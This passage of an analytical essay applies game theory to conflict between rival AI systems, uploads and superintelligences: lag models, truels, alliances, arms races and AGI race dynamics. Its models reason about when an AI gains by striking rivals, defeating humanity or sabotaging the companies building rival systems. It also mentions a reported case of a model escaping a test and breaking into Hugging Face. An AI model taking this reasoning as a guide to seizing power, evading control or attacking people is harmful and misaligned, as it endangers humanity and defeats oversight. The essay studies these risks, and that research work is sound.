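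Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein also suggest giving each system less information about its opponent's abilities, to make a would-be attacker less confident. But in Fearon's theory, secrecy about strength is a cause of war because it stops rivals from finding a deal. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein notice the conflict and reply that the systems they consider can't make deals. Secrecy is therefore sensible only if they are right about that.

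### Could the rivals make a deal?

Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein think B can't buy peace from A, for two reasons that come from Fearon. Each side has private information, and neither can trust the other's promises. Paying A gains B nothing if A would still profit from attacking afterwards. They add that A's chance of winning should stay constant or rise over time, as long as abilities grow at least linearly, so any payment only strengthens A for a later attack.

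That last claim depends on how strength determines the chance of winning. The paper mentions two common formulas, one based on the difference between the two sides' strength and one based on the ratio. Suppose both sides gain strength at the same constant rate, starting from zero, and A started 60 days before B. The difference in strength never changes, but A is twice as strong as B when B is 60 days old and only 10 percent stronger when B is 600 days old. On the simplest ratio formula, A's chance of winning falls from 67 to 52 percent over that period. This gives A a reason to attack early, but B also has less to fear from a deal, because A will be in a weaker position to break it later.

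If the difference is what counts, A's chances don't get worse, so it loses nothing by waiting. That fits badly with the rest of the model, in which A has to attack before B's defence is ready. If A can wait, it might also find peace more profitable. With the payoffs above, trade worth more than 30 to A would make it leave B alone even if victory were certain. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein accept that trade could give the leader a reason to keep an agreement.

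In the first case, A's attack lands on day 6 and B doesn't finish its takeoff until day 60, so B may not be able to negotiate by then. A would have to negotiate with the people building B instead.

### More rounds and partial victories

The model has a single round of action. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein justify this by arguing that the first encounter is likely to decide the matter, since either one side disables the other or both survive. But a leader with a long head start doesn't have to choose between attack and defence. In the first case, A can finish a defence on day 3 and still land an attack on day 9, before B is safe on day 63. In general, A can defend first and still win if B's lag is longer than the time an attack takes. A leader that far ahead has a motive only for a preventive strike, not a preemptive one, and has weeks to decide against it.

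The assumption that attacks either succeed or fail completely also favours the attacker. By definition, a successful attack leaves the victim permanently powerless, unable to retaliate from a surviving submarine or return from a hidden backup. With the payoffs above, a chance of fatal retaliation above 30 percent would deter A, even with a 60-day lead.

### Finding and fixing software flaws

Whether defence takes longer than attack is partly a question about computer security. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein rely on *How does the offense-defense balance scale?* (Garfinkel and Dafoe, 2019), which models a search for undiscovered flaws in the defender's software. The attacker can use any flaw it finds that the defender misses.

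Suppose there are *N* flaws, and each side finds *x* of them at random. The attacker can expect *x*(1 − *x*/*N*) usable flaws. With 10 flaws in all, the numbers are:

| Flaws each side finds | Flaws the attacker can use, on average |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 |
| 5 | 2.5 |
| 9 | 0.9 |
| 10 | 0 |

When both sides search for flaws only a little, they rarely find the same ones, so the attacker gains. When both search very thoroughly, the defender finds nearly every flaw, leaving the attacker almost none to use. Garfinkel and Dafoe found the same pattern in a model of ground invasions, where a small army leaves gaps in its line and a large one fills them. They expect better automated tools to help attackers first and defenders later. Superintelligences would presumably search very thoroughly, which is some reason to expect defence to win between them. However, Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein use the early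 part of the pattern, where attackers gain, to argue that defence is slower.

The model assumes that the defender fixes every flaw it finds. If the defender can fix only three in the time available, the attacker can use 3.5 flaws on average when both sides find five, and 7 when both find all ten. In that case, better searching helps the attacker at every stage.

Events in 2026 look more like this second version. *Bugmageddon?* (Hendrix and Faler, 2026) reports that since Anthropic introduced its model Claude Mythos Preview in April, AI systems have found flaws faster than companies and governments can fix them. The year's count of publicly disclosed flaws passed 100,000 in November, more than double the total for 2025. Outages at Microsoft, Apple, the US National Security Agency and elsewhere suggest that hurried repairs are breaking things.

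Finding a flaw helps both sides, but only the defender has to check the report, write a repair and install it everywhere. *High volume AI vulnerability reports* (Stenberg, 2026) describes this work for curl, a data-transfer program with billions of installations. Each report takes hours or days to assess, and few contain a fix, though fixing a confirmed flaw is usually quick. AI can do some of the checking. *Maintainers don't need more AI bug reports. They need fixes* (Wolf and Cochran, 2026) describes a pilot in which GitHub and Microsoft reduced thousands of raw AI findings to 99 checked reports for six projects. Writing the repairs is harder to automate. *Half of the AI patches don't work with Keith Hoodlet* (Bressers, 2026) refers to a study co-written by Hoodlet, which found that about half of AI-generated repairs fail.

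Installation adds more delay. Canonical, the company behind the Ubuntu operating system, has moved to a two-week cycle for stable updates because AI finds so many bugs, according to Slashdot's *AI Finds So Many Linux Bugs* (2026). Suppose a flaw takes four days to find, and then either two days to exploit or fourteen to repair, including installation. An attack takes six days and a defence eighteen. If AI cuts the search to one day, the times fall to three and fifteen. Both sides save three days, so the attacker still finishes first, even without a head start. Rival uploads might repair flaws faster than today's companies, because an upload that controls all its own machines could set thousands of copies of itself to test a repair and then install it everywhere at once.

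Garfinkel and Dafoe also assumed that the two sides' discoveries overlap no more than chance would suggest, and noted that any extra overlap would help the defender. Stenberg does receive duplicate reports, because several people run the same tools. Two uploads copied from one brain might find even more of the same flaws, since they would tend to look in the same places. Garfinkel and Dafoe assumed, too, that no new flaws appear during the search. That looks less safe, because AI coding tools are adding to the backlog of security work, according to OpenSSF's *The AI Security Gap Hiding in Software Maintenance* (2026).

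The kind of flaw matters as well as the number. *Google: AI Is Changing the Pace and Profile of Vulnerability Discovery* (Kovacs, 2026) reports Google's finding that flaws discovered by AI are more likely than others to let an attacker run its own code on a remote machine. An upload could use such a flaw to capture its rival's computers intact.

Researchers disagree about whether attackers or defenders have the advantage in cyber conflict. *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (Lohn, 2025) collects nine published arguments for each side. In *Deception and Detection*, and more briefly in the Irregular Warfare Initiative's *AI in Cyber Conflict*, Lennart Maschmeyer expects attackers to have a short-lived advantage while defenders are slow to adopt AI, and defenders to have a lasting one after that. Attackers need creativity and deceit, which he considers weak points of AI,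 while defenders need to spot patterns quickly, which AI does well. His example is an OpenAI model that escaped from a test and broke into Hugging Face. The model carried out 17,600 actions in four days, and Hugging Face's own AI agents detected it almost immediately.

Maschmeyer's forecast is about AI systems with particular weaknesses that rival uploads or superintelligences might not share. An upload of a talented hacker would be as inventive and deceitful as the original, and could work much faster. A superintelligence would by definition be better at deceit than any human, although its rival might be equally good at detecting deceit.

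## Two rivals, three rivals, many rivals

So far A has had only one opponent. With several, A must defeat more enemies before it is safe, and more of them might attack it. A fight between any two rivals also leaves the others unharmed, and the weaker ones can unite against the strongest. Some of these effects encourage a first strike and others discourage it, so the number of rivals alone doesn't determine how dangerous the situation is.

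### More opponents to beat, and more to fear

If A has a 90 percent chance of disabling each opponent, and the results are independent, its chance of disabling all of them is 66 percent with four opponents and 39 percent with nine.

Whether this deters A depends on how bad failure would be. In the lag model, victory was worth 100 to A, leaving its opponent alone was worth 70, and a failed attack was worth 60. With those values, A needed a 25 percent chance of winning to justify an attack, so it would take on as many as 13 opponents. If failure is fatal and worth nothing, A needs a 70 percent chance, so it would attack three opponents but not four.

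More rivals also mean more possible attackers. If each has a 1 percent chance per year of starting a war, the yearly chance of war is about 2 percent with two rivals and 10 percent with ten. Over a decade, the chance is 18 percent with two and 63 percent with ten.

But having more opponents doesn't necessarily put A itself in more danger. With one opponent, A has a 1 percent chance of being attacked each year. With nine opponents that each choose a single victim at random, the chance is still about 1 percent, because each has nine possible victims instead of one. A's risk rises to 8.6 percent only if every attacker strikes all its rivals at once.

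That increase could start the unravelling described earlier, in which fear of a few aggressors spreads to everyone else. In one version of that example, 1 percent of possible players were aggressors and nobody else would attack if the risk was below 10 percent, so peace could survive. With eleven opponents, the chance that at least one is an aggressor is 10.5 percent. If aggressors attack everyone, the most nervous of the other players have a reason to strike.

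To compare the two effects, suppose every attack is aimed at all opponents, and that failing and being attacked are both fatal. A has *k* opponents, and each will attack with probability *r*. Attacking is worth 100 × 0.9*ᵏ* to A, and waiting is worth 70 × (1 − *r*)*ᵏ*. If *r* is zero, A attacks up to three opponents. If *r* is 5 percent, it attacks up to six. If *r* is above 10 percent, A attacks any number of opponents, and each extra opponent strengthens its reason to attack. Extra opponents therefore make A more cautious only if each is less likely to attack A than to survive an attack by A.

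Saklakov conjectures that, in a world with several AI systems, a single system that stands to gain by seizing power could destabilise the whole group. Peace would then require every advanced system to have a reason not to fight. The conjecture fits the formula, since waiting is worthless to A if even one opponent is certain to attack. But the formula leaves out the possibility that the others defend themselves or act together against the aggressor, which they might do if they knew which one it was.

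In Chupilkin's experiment with language models, war was more common with three players than with two. The extra player explains only part of the increase, because each player was also more likely to attack. In the two-player games, 79 of 160 players (49 percent) attacked, compared with 149 of 240 (62 percent) in the three-player games. Even Claude Sonnet, which had never gone to war with a single opponent, did so in 30 percent of its three-player games.

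Chupilkin's rules may exaggerate the danger of adding a player. An attack has no particular target, and a player that waits while anyone else attacks gets the worst outcome. A third player can therefore be a threat or a victim, but it can't gain by staying out of a fight between the other two.

### When two rivals fight, a third may win

Game theorists study the bystander's advantage with a three-way duel, or "truel". Shooter A always hits, B hits two times in three, and C one time in three. They take turns, with C first, then B, then A, until only one is left. Each knows how accurate the others are and wants to be the last survivor. The puzzle page *3-way shootout* shows that C's best first move is to miss on purpose.

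If C shot B, A would then shoot C. If C shot A, B would have the next shot at C, and C's chance of surviving would be only 1/7. If C misses on purpose, B has to shoot at A, because A would otherwise shoot B as the more dangerous opponent. There are then two possibilities:

- B hits A, with probability 2/3. C now has the first shot in a duel with B, which C wins with probability 3/7.
- B misses, with probability 1/3, and A shoots B. C now has one shot at A, which hits with probability 1/3.

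C's chance of winning is therefore 2/3 × 3/7 + 1/3 × 1/3, which is 25/63, or about 40 percent. B's chance is 24/63 and A's is 14/63, so A, the best shot, is the least likely to survive. If C had aimed at A instead, C's chance would have been only 31 percent.

C gains by missing because the other two then fight each other, and C gets the first shot at the survivor. *On the Nash Equilibria of a Simple Discounted Duel* (2023) quotes the computer scientist Donald Knuth's remark that passing gives an opponent no reason, as far as survival is concerned, to shoot back. A weak upload might be safest staying out of a fight between stronger ones and visibly threatening neither.

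But A's weakness depends heavily on who fires first. If A does, it shoots B, and C gets only one shot before A fires again. In a third version, chance decides who fires each time.

| Order of fire | A wins | B wins | C wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| C, then B, then A | 22% | 38% | 40% |
| A first | 67% | 0% | 33% |
| Drawn at random before each shot | 38% | 33% | 29% |

A superintelligence that is both stronger and faster than its rivals would be more like A in the second row. The strongest rival is in the most danger when the others can act before it does.

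When turns are random, C does better by firing at A than by missing on purpose, and the weakest player can still have the best chance of winning if the players are closer in accuracy. Ferguson's *Choice of Weapons for the Truel* gives an example with hit rates of 80, 60 and 40 percent. The strongest player wins 30 percent of the time, the middle one 33 percent and the weakest 37 percent, because the two weaker players both aim at the strongest.

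Ferguson also lets the players choose their accuracy one after another, each seeing the earlier choices but not allowed to copy them exactly. When turns to fire are random, the first player chooses 50 percent, the second 100 percent, and the third just under 50 percent. The third has the best chance of winning, at 5/12, even though it could have chosen near-perfect accuracy. This suggests that rivals might choose to stay weaker than the leader, or hide their strength. But the value of strength again depends on the order of moves. When the weakest always fires first and the others follow in order of accuracy, the last player to choose does best by choosing 100 percent.

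The weakest player doesn't always have the advantage. In *Distribution of winners in truel games*, Toral and Amengual calculated who would win if many trios of players with random accuracy fought. When turns were random, players who never missed won most often. When the weakest fired first, the most common winners were players who hit about 57 percent of the time.

The weakest player can still have the best chance of winning when there are more than three players. *Survival of the Weakest in N-Person Duels and the Maintenance of Variation* (Archetti, 2011) considers four players with hit rates of 100, 90, 80 and 70 percent. Their respective chances of winning are 18, 21, 27 and 34 percent. The weakest can also do best when the target of an attack immediately shoots back.

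Weapons that hit the wrong rival change this result. In Ferguson's example with random turns, Archetti's formulas give all three players equal chances if one in eight of each player's hits lands on the wrong opponent. If it happens more often, the strongest player has the best chance. Malicious code that spreads through a shared network could be such a weapon, because the attacker can't be sure of sparing the weakest rival.

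Fighting can also weaken the winner. Suppose A, B and C have 5, 4 and 3 units of computing power, the larger side always wins, and the winner loses as much as the loser had. If A attacks B, A is left with 1 unit and C can destroy it. If A attacks C, A is left with 2 and B can destroy it. If B attacks C, B is left with 1 and A can destroy it. So none of them wants to start a fight, although A would attack B if C didn't exist.

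This restraint disappears if the winner can capture enough of the loser's computers. If A beats B and captures more than half of B's 4 units, it has more than 3 and can then beat C. So poor computer security makes a strike more attractive with three rivals, as it does with two.

All these duels assume that each player wants to be the sole survivor. If the players care only about surviving, all three can keep missing on purpose. *Truel in the Sun* (2020) summarises work by Marc Kilgour and Steven Brams, who found that even with unlimited ammunition a truel may end with several survivors, because nobody wants to fire first. They also found that small changes in the rules, such as a limit on the number of rounds, can greatly change the best strategy.

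### Uniting against the leader

Weak rivals can unite against a stronger one instead of waiting for others to fight. Suppose A has 40 units of strength, and B, C and D have 20 each. If the stronger side always wins, A can destroy any one of them but would lose to all three together. The three therefore need to unite before A attacks, which gives A a reason to attack early.

Rivals have less need for an alliance if greater strength improves the odds of winning but doesn't guarantee it. Suppose that each side's chance of winning equals its share of the total strength in the fight, and that A has a 40 percent chance against its three rivals together. If A instead attacks them one at a time and captures each victim's strength, its chances in the successive fights are 2/3, 3/4 and 4/5. Its chance of winning all three is also 40 percent, so the alliance doesn't reduce A's chance of total victory.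 The alliance does prevent A from winning one or two fights and then stopping.

An alliance can also fail because its members would gain different amounts from it. In the truel in which C fires first, B would like C to join in shooting at A. That would raise B's chance of winning from 38 to 54 percent but lower C's from 40 to 31 percent, so C does better by letting B take the risk. B and C would also become enemies once A was gone. Kilgour and Brams found that pacts in truels are generally fragile.

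Uploads or superintelligences might be able to negotiate an alliance much faster than human governments, but that speed can't help if the potential allies don't exist yet. In the first numerical case of the lag model, A's attack was ready after 6 days and the next rival appeared only after 60.

### The lag model with many rivals

Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein extended their lag model to any number of AI systems. In this version, an attacker strikes all the others at once and achieves total victory only if its attack is ready before any opponent's defence is.

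They expect extra rivals to encourage defence. An attacker has more defences to beat and must divide its resources among more targets, while a defender has more possible attacks to guard against. Uncertainty about who is ahead adds to the effect. If ten systems don't know the order in which they started, each has only a 10 percent chance of being first.

The premise that an attacker must fight everyone at once is questionable. Suppose A needs 10 days to attack one opponent, and so 30 days to attack three at once. Defending takes 8 days, and B, C and D start 5, 15 and 25 days after A. In the table, day 0 is when A is ready to act.

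| Opponent | Defence ready | Result if A attacks all at once | Result if A attacks one at a time |
|---|---|---|---|
| B | Day 13 | Fails on day 30 | Succeeds on day 10 |
| C | Day 23 | Fails on day 30 | Succeeds on day 20 |
| D | Day 33 | Succeeds on day 30 | Succeeds on day 30 |

A defeats all three by attacking them one at a time, before any of them can prepare an attack of its own. If they had all started on day 5, their defences would have been ready on day 13, and A could have stopped only one. Rivals that appear close together in time therefore protect each other.

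The model also counts anything short of total victory as failure. An attacker with a 90 percent chance against each of nine opponents has only a 39 percent chance of beating them all, but it beats about eight on average. It might consider that well worth the effort if the remaining opponent can't retaliate.

The argument that a crowded world encourages systems to defend also assumes that a finished defence stops attacks from every source. But a defence against one kind of attack may not work against another. If nine rivals attack in different ways, and A's defence has an independent 90 percent chance of stopping each one, A has about a 39 percent chance of surviving. Defence then becomes less reliable as the number of rivals grows, which weakens the argument.

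Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein don't conclude that more AI projects would necessarily be safer overall. More projects would make it harder for humanity to decide never to build power-seeking AI, or to detect and disable such systems.

### Waiting while rivals multiply

In the lag model, the number of rivals is fixed. If new rivals keep appearing, a system that waits may become stronger but also face more competitors.

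Suppose an AI must defeat humanity and then fight every other AI for control of the world. Its chance of defeating humanity grows over time, and each AI has an equal chance of winning that fight. Its overall chance of victory is therefore its chance of defeating humanity divided by the number of AIs.

Consider two AIs that each start alone with a 1 percent chance of defeating humanity. The fast grower's chance doubles every year until it reaches 100 percent, while the number of AIs grows by half every year. For the slow grower, the two growth rates are swapped.

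| Years waited | Fast grower's chance of final victory | Slow grower's chance of final victory |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 1% |
| 3 | 2.4% | 0.4% |
| 6 | 5.6% | 0.2% |
| 9 | 2.6% | 0.1% |

The fast grower should wait about six and a half years, until it is certain to defeat humanity, and then attack. The slow grower should attack at once, despite a 99 percent chance of failing, because its chances would only get worse. This gives it a reason to strike preventively against rivals that don't exist yet.

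New rivals can also make a quick, risky plan better than a slow, reliable one. If the fast grower had a plan that reached a 50 percent chance of success after three and a half years and never improved, its overall chance would be about 12 percent, compared with at most 7 percent under the slower plan. The fast grower could also try to slow the arrival of new rivals, for example by sabotaging the companies that build them.

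These conclusions depend on the assumption that an AI that never attacks gets nothing, which makes even a tiny chance of victory better than peace. Suppose instead that, in peace, humanity and each of the *N* AIs would get an equal share of the world, and that an AI values a share in proportion to its size. Peace is then worth 1/(*N* + 1) of the whole, while an attack is worth *P*/*N*, where *P* is the chance of defeating humanity. Attacking is better only if *P* is greater than *N*/(*N* + 1). This threshold is 50 percent with one AI, 80 percent with four and 93 percent with fourteen.

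The slow grower with a 1 percent chance would now keep the peace. But it would do so only if it expected its share to last, and it has good reason to doubt that faster rivals will keep treating it as an equal. The model also assumes that all the rivals have equal chances in the final war, although the slow grower would probably be among the weakest.

### Two great powers or several?

Political scientists have long argued about whether two great powers are more likely to keep the peace than several. Kenneth Waltz, the best-known defender of the view that two are, argues that when there are more, states rely on allies as well as their own efforts for security. A state can then misjudge how strong an alliance is, or whether its members will fight. With only two great powers, in his view, each knows where the main danger lies and can respond by building up its own strength.

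Karl Deutsch and J. David Singer argued the opposite in *Multipolar Power Systems and International Stability* (1964), that war should become less likely as the number of powers grows. Each power then has less attention for any one of the others. In a system of ten powers, each can give every other only about 11 percent of its attention on average, compared with all of it in a system of two. This makes war less likely if a quarrel needs a certain amount of attention before it can become a war. States that oppose each other on one issue may also need each other on another.

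The argument about attention is weaker for uploads, because an upload with enough hardware could assign a separate copy of itself to watch each rival. Waltz's concern about misjudged alliances might matter more. Ten rivals can form 1,013 groups of two or more, and even a superintelligence would need to know its rivals' intentions to calculate which groups would hold together.

History doesn't settle the dispute. The main evidence for Waltz's view is that the United States and the Soviet Union never fought a major war against each other. But that is a single case, and their rough equality or their nuclear weapons may have kept the peace, rather than the number of powers. Older contests between two dominant powers, such as Athens and Sparta or Rome and Carthage, ended in major wars.

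Singer and two colleagues later studied wars between 1820 and 1965. They found that when a few major powers held most of the strength, war was more common in the nineteenth century but less common in the twentieth. Ted Hopf compared Europe before and after the 1520s, when a system of several great powers became one dominated by two, and found little change in the amount of war. He thought the balance between attack and defence mattered more than the number of powers.

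Whether powers have nuclear weapons may also matter more than how many powers there are. The National Interest's *Waltzing to Armageddon?* quotes Waltz's view that even weak states can build small nuclear forces that would survive an attack and deter the strongest powers. If no state can be confident of disarming another, it matters little which is stronger. By that argument, ten uploads that could all retaliate would be safer than two that couldn't.

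But extra rivals also make it harder to tell who attacked. When there are ten rivals instead of two, the victim has nine suspects instead of one. An attacker might even want the victim to strike back at the wrong rival, because the attacker could then gain while the other two fight.

### What counts as one rival?

These arguments require a way to count rivals, and the right count depends on the question. The likelihood that someone starts a war depends on the number of independent decision-makers, so a united superorganism counts once, while the difficulty of destroying everyone else depends on the number of independent defences.

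Suppose ten uploads have different aims, and each has a 1 percent chance per year of starting a war. The yearly risk of war is then about 10 percent. If they all run on software with the same flaw, one method of attack might defeat all nine opponents, so an attacker's chance of total victory could stay at 90 percent, the same as against a single opponent, instead of falling to 39 percent. If the ten instead share their aims but run on different software, they are unlikely to fight each other, and an outsider would have to defeat each one separately.

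Many cases will fall between these two. Suppose A thinks there is a 30 percent chance that its nine opponents share a flaw, in which case one attack has a 90 percent chance of defeating them all. Otherwise their defences are independent, and A's chance of defeating them all is 39 percent. A's overall chance of total victory is then 0.3 × 90 + 0.7 × 39, or about 54 percent. Even the possibility of a shared flaw removes much of the protection that comes from having many rivals.

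Minds copied from one scan may also make the same decision at the same time. In Chupilkin's experiment, each game was between instances of the same model, and in about half of the three-player wars all three attacked at once. They were still separate players, with no shared aim and no way to coordinate, but one false alarm might make all of them attack.

The number of rivals can also change without anyone being created or destroyed. Ten uploads that form two firm alliances become two players, and the earlier two-player arguments apply to them. A superorganism whose copies begin to disagree may become several players during a crisis. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* assumes only two states in its model because few states have the computing power and talent to develop superintelligence. That may be reasonable for counting states, but each state could build several superintelligences with different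 aims.

Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein suggest that more varied AI systems would have more to gain from trade and be harder for a single attacker to disable. But variety would also make it harder to align them all with human interests using one method.

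## The arms race and its effect on the temptation to strike

The danger rivals pose to each other depends on what they build as well as on their number. In the lag model, each side needed a fixed time to prepare an attack or a defence, whereas in an arms race each side chooses what to build, and how fast, in response to the other.

Suppose A buys a million computers to run guards. The same machines could run attackers, so B feels less safe and buys a million of its own, which leaves A no safer than before. Political scientists call this the security dilemma, which *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (Jervis, 1978) defined as a situation in which many of the steps that make one state safer make others less safe. *The Security Dilemma Revisited* summarises the argument as an explanation of how states with compatible goals can still end up at war. The dilemma is mildest when defence has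 the advantage over attack, and when states can tell defensive weapons from offensive ones. It is almost impossible to tell whether computers are for defence or attack, but a stored backup is clearly defensive because nobody can attack with a file that isn't running.

### Weapons that calm and weapons that alarm

In the earlier stag hunt between two superintelligences, peace was worth 50 to each, striking alone 45, both attacking 20, and being struck 10. Suppose both sides now build either weapons that would survive a first strike or weapons that could destroy the other side's weapons before it can use them.

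| What both sides build | Lone strike (*F*) | Being struck (*S*) | A should strike if the chance of attack is above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing new | 45 | 10 | 33% |
| Weapons that survive a first strike | 40 | 15 | 67% |
| Weapons that disarm the other side | 48 | 5 | 12% |

An arms race to protect the ability to retaliate makes each side slower to attack, while a race to build disarming weapons makes each side quicker to attack, even though the two races may cost the same and look equally hostile. If disarming weapons improve until *F* passes 50, the game becomes a prisoner's dilemma.

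The same type of weapon can raise or lower the temptation to strike, depending on how many each side has. Suppose a missile aimed at an enemy missile destroys it 80 percent of the time, an attacker fires everything it has, and the prospect of 20 surviving missiles is enough to deter it. With 50 missiles each, only 10 would survive an attack, so neither side is safe. With 100 each, 20 would survive, so both sides are deterred. But if A has 150 and B has 100, A can aim a second missile at half of its targets, and only about 12 of B's missiles would survive. The race therefore ends in stable peace if both sides reach 100 together, and it is most dangerous when one pulls ahead on the way.

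Intriligator and Brito (1984), in *Can Arms Races Lead to the Outbreak of War?*, reached similar conclusions with a model of a missile war between two nuclear powers. An arms race can lead to peace or to war, and so can disarmament, depending on how many weapons each side has at the start and at the end. They also found that a race to improve weapons rather than add more can make a crisis less stable. In their example, if better guidance raises the success rate from 80 to 95 percent, only 5 of 100 missiles survive and deterrence fails on both sides.

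The warning about disarmament is the weaker one. Mayer (1986), in *Arms Races and War Initiation*, found that such results depend heavily on their assumptions, and that in alternative models mutual disarmament to moderate levels doesn't make war more likely and may make it less likely. If 10 surviving missiles were enough to deter an attacker, 50 on each side would be as safe as 100. The warning about quality is more relevant to uploads, because they would spend much of their arms race searching for flaws in each other's software, and one discovery could expose every hidden site at once.

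An arms race by itself is a poor predictor of war. *Arms Races and the Opportunity for Peace* (1988) models conflict as a series of decisions and concludes that arms races are neither necessary nor sufficient for war, and that the absence of one can sometimes lead to violence. Glaser, in *When Are Arms Races Dangerous?*, suggests judging an arms build-up by whether it was the state's best way to protect itself. By that standard, an upload that could make itself safe with hidden, armed sites would have little justification for a programme to find other uploads' sites.

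### Racing in copies and in minds

Uploads can also compete by making better use of their hardware. Shulman describes saving an upload's state when it is rested and alert, running a copy from that state for each short task, and deleting the copy afterwards. This might multiply output several times for tasks that take less than an hour. A superorganism could also teach thousands or millions of copies in different ways and use the best as the template for the next generation.

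The most dangerous competition is in changes to the uploads' minds. Shulman expects an unregulated market to drive uploads' wages down until they barely cover the rent on their hardware. A lineage that becomes slightly more productive can then outbid the others for computers, and those that fall behind can't afford to run. If some alterations raise productivity but also carry a risk of insanity or changed values, competition could force nearly everyone to adopt them. Shulman warns that the population might eventually become one that earlier humans and uploads would have considered worthless.

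Small risks add up quickly in such a race. Suppose each alteration makes an upload 10 percent more productive and has a 2 percent chance of changing its values without anyone noticing. After 35 alterations, the upload is 28 times as productive as one that refused them all, but it has a slightly less than even chance of still having its original values. Tests on copies would catch obvious madness more easily than a subtle change of aims. A saved version of the original offers little protection, since the altered upload controls the machines and may not want to restore it.

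Two uploads that each rule a country with computers to spare wouldn't face Shulman's threat of being priced out of existence. They would feel the same pressure only if a small lead in productivity could become a decisive military lead. That is more plausible for economies that double every few weeks than for human ones.

Self-modification also makes a strike more tempting, because A's knowledge of B goes out of date. In one earlier example, a 1 percent chance that the other side was an aggressor was enough to make every player attack. If half of all accidental value changes produce an aggressor, a single modification with a 2 percent risk of such a change creates a 1 percent chance that B becomes one, even if A has trusted B for years. A might prefer to attack while B is still the mind it knows. Shulman advises selecting, testing and cultivating the first uploads carefully, before competition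 begins to shape them.

### When the careless team wins

Self-modification is one example of a race in which speed reduces safety and everyone may suffer from the winner's mistakes. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013) built a simple model of such races in *Racing to the Precipice*, with teams competing to create the first powerful AI.

Each team has an ability, equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and a maximum *μ*, and chooses a level of safety *s* between 0 and 1. Its score is its ability minus its safety, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works properly with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster. A team's payoff is 1 if it succeeds, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − *e* if another team succeeds, where *e* measures enmity. When *e* is 0, a team doesn't care which team succeeds, and when *e* is 1, a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

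If no team knows any team's ability, including its own, a team that cuts its safety by a tiny amount *ε* raises its chance of winning by *ε*/*μ*. Winning instead of losing is worth *se*, so the team gains *εse*/*μ*. But with *n* teams, it already had a 1/*n* chance of winning, and in that case it has added *ε* to the risk of disaster, for an expected loss of *ε*/*n*. The gain equals the loss when *s* = *μ*/(*en*). More teams and more enmity therefore mean less safety, while a larger *μ* means more safety, because cutting safety improves a team's chance of winning by less when abilities differ widely.

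If everyone's ability is public, the danger depends on the gap between the best two teams. To overtake a leader with safety *s* and a lead of *Δ*, the second team would have to cut its own safety to just below *s* − *Δ*. It would do so only if winning at that safety level were worth more to it than letting the leader win, which is worth *s*(1 − *e*). The highest safety level at which the leader still wins is therefore *Δ*/*e*. With full enmity (*e* = 1) and a lead of 0.2, the leader wins but has an 80 percent chance of causing a disaster.

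The table gives the chance of disaster by the formulas in *Racing to the Precipice*, with *μ* set at 2.

| What each team knows | 2 teams, *e* = 1 | 5 teams, *e* = 1 | 2 teams, *e* = 0.5 | 5 teams, *e* = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's ability | 0% | 60% | 0% | 20% |
| Only its own | 33% | 67% | 19% | 44% |
| Everyone's | 42% | 67% | 23% | 45% |

Surprisingly, the race becomes more dangerous when teams know their own or their rivals' capabilities. Teams without this knowledge all choose the same moderate level of caution. A team that knows it is weak takes more risk, and a leader that can see a close follower has to take more risk too.

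Public knowledge can be safer than private knowledge, however, when enmity and *μ* are both low. Adding teams can also lower the risk if each knows only its own ability and *μ* is high. With *μ* at 5 and *e* at 0.5, increasing the number of teams from two to five cuts the risk from 3 percent to 1.3 percent. Only weak teams take risks in that case, and a weak team seldom beats four others.

The result about knowledge also depends on the rule that the highest score always wins. *Information Hazards in Races for Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Emery, Park and Trager, 2022, preliminary draft) lets luck play a part, so that a small lead only improves a team's chances. Public knowledge is then often safer than private knowledge, because teams that discover a wide gap between them compete less hard, though teams that discover they are level still cut corners. Rivals copied from the same brain,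 with similar amounts of hardware, might often be nearly level, so openness could be dangerous for them even in this version.

### Does a worse disaster restrain the racers?

*Racing to the Precipice* assumes that competitors at full enmity consider a disaster no worse than a rival's victory. If a disaster could be far worse, fear of it might restrain everyone. Two recent papers disagree about whether it would.

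Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner’s Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, consider two countries that each choose a normal pace or an accelerated one that neglects safety. If either accelerates, both bear a cost *c* for the added risk of disaster. Suppose being first is worth 100 and being second 20, and that a country that accelerates alone has an 80 percent chance of being first. If both go at the same pace, their chances are even. A's average payoffs are then:

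| | Rival keeps a normal pace | Rival accelerates |
|---|---|---|
| **A keeps a normal pace** | 60 | 36 − *c* |
| **A accelerates** | 84 − *c* | 60 − *c* |

If *c* is below 24, A does better by accelerating, whatever its rival does, and the game is a prisoner's dilemma. Above 24, A prefers a normal pace as long as its rival keeps one too, which makes the game a stag hunt. Restraint becomes stable, though not certain, once the harm from a disaster exceeds the gain a country can expect from accelerating alone.

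David Tan reaches a much bleaker conclusion in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*. Suppose AGI is worth 30 to the side that deploys it first and nothing to the other. Deployment costs 10 and carries a 20 percent chance that the system escapes control and harms both sides equally. One side, A, compares deploying now with letting its rival do so.

| | Disaster costs each side 100 | Disaster costs each side 1,000 |
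|---|---|---|
| A deploys first | 24 − 20 − 10 = −6 | 24 − 200 − 10 = −186 |
| The rival deploys first | −20 | −200 |
| A's gain from going first | 14 | 14 |

The expected harm from disaster is the same in both rows, so it cancels out when A compares them. In general, if *π* is the chance that the system is safe, *V* the prize, *D* the harm from disaster and *I* the cost of deployment, the expected value of going first is *πV* − (1 − *π*)*D* − *I* and that of going second is −(1 − *π*)*D*. The difference is *πV* − *I*, which doesn't contain *D*. In a nuclear first strike, by contrast, the attacker can avoid the retaliation by not attacking.

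With these numbers, A prefers going first to going second whenever the prize is worth more than 12.5. But deployment is worth its risks only if the prize is above 37.5. Tan calls the range between these two values the "suicide region", where each side deploys even though it expects to lose by doing so. A worse disaster widens the region, and if a disaster means a loss of 1,000, the upper limit rises to 262.5.

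Beliefs about safety can further increase the pressure to go first. Suppose A thinks its own system has an 80 percent chance of being safe and its rival's only 70 percent. Going first then also reduces A's expected loss from disaster, by 10 if a disaster would mean a loss of 100 and by 100 if it would mean a loss of 1,000. If each side thinks its own system is safer, fear of disaster makes both move faster. Tan infers that a "warning shot", a limited accident that makes everyone take the danger more seriously, won't slow the race unless it also changes the payoffs.

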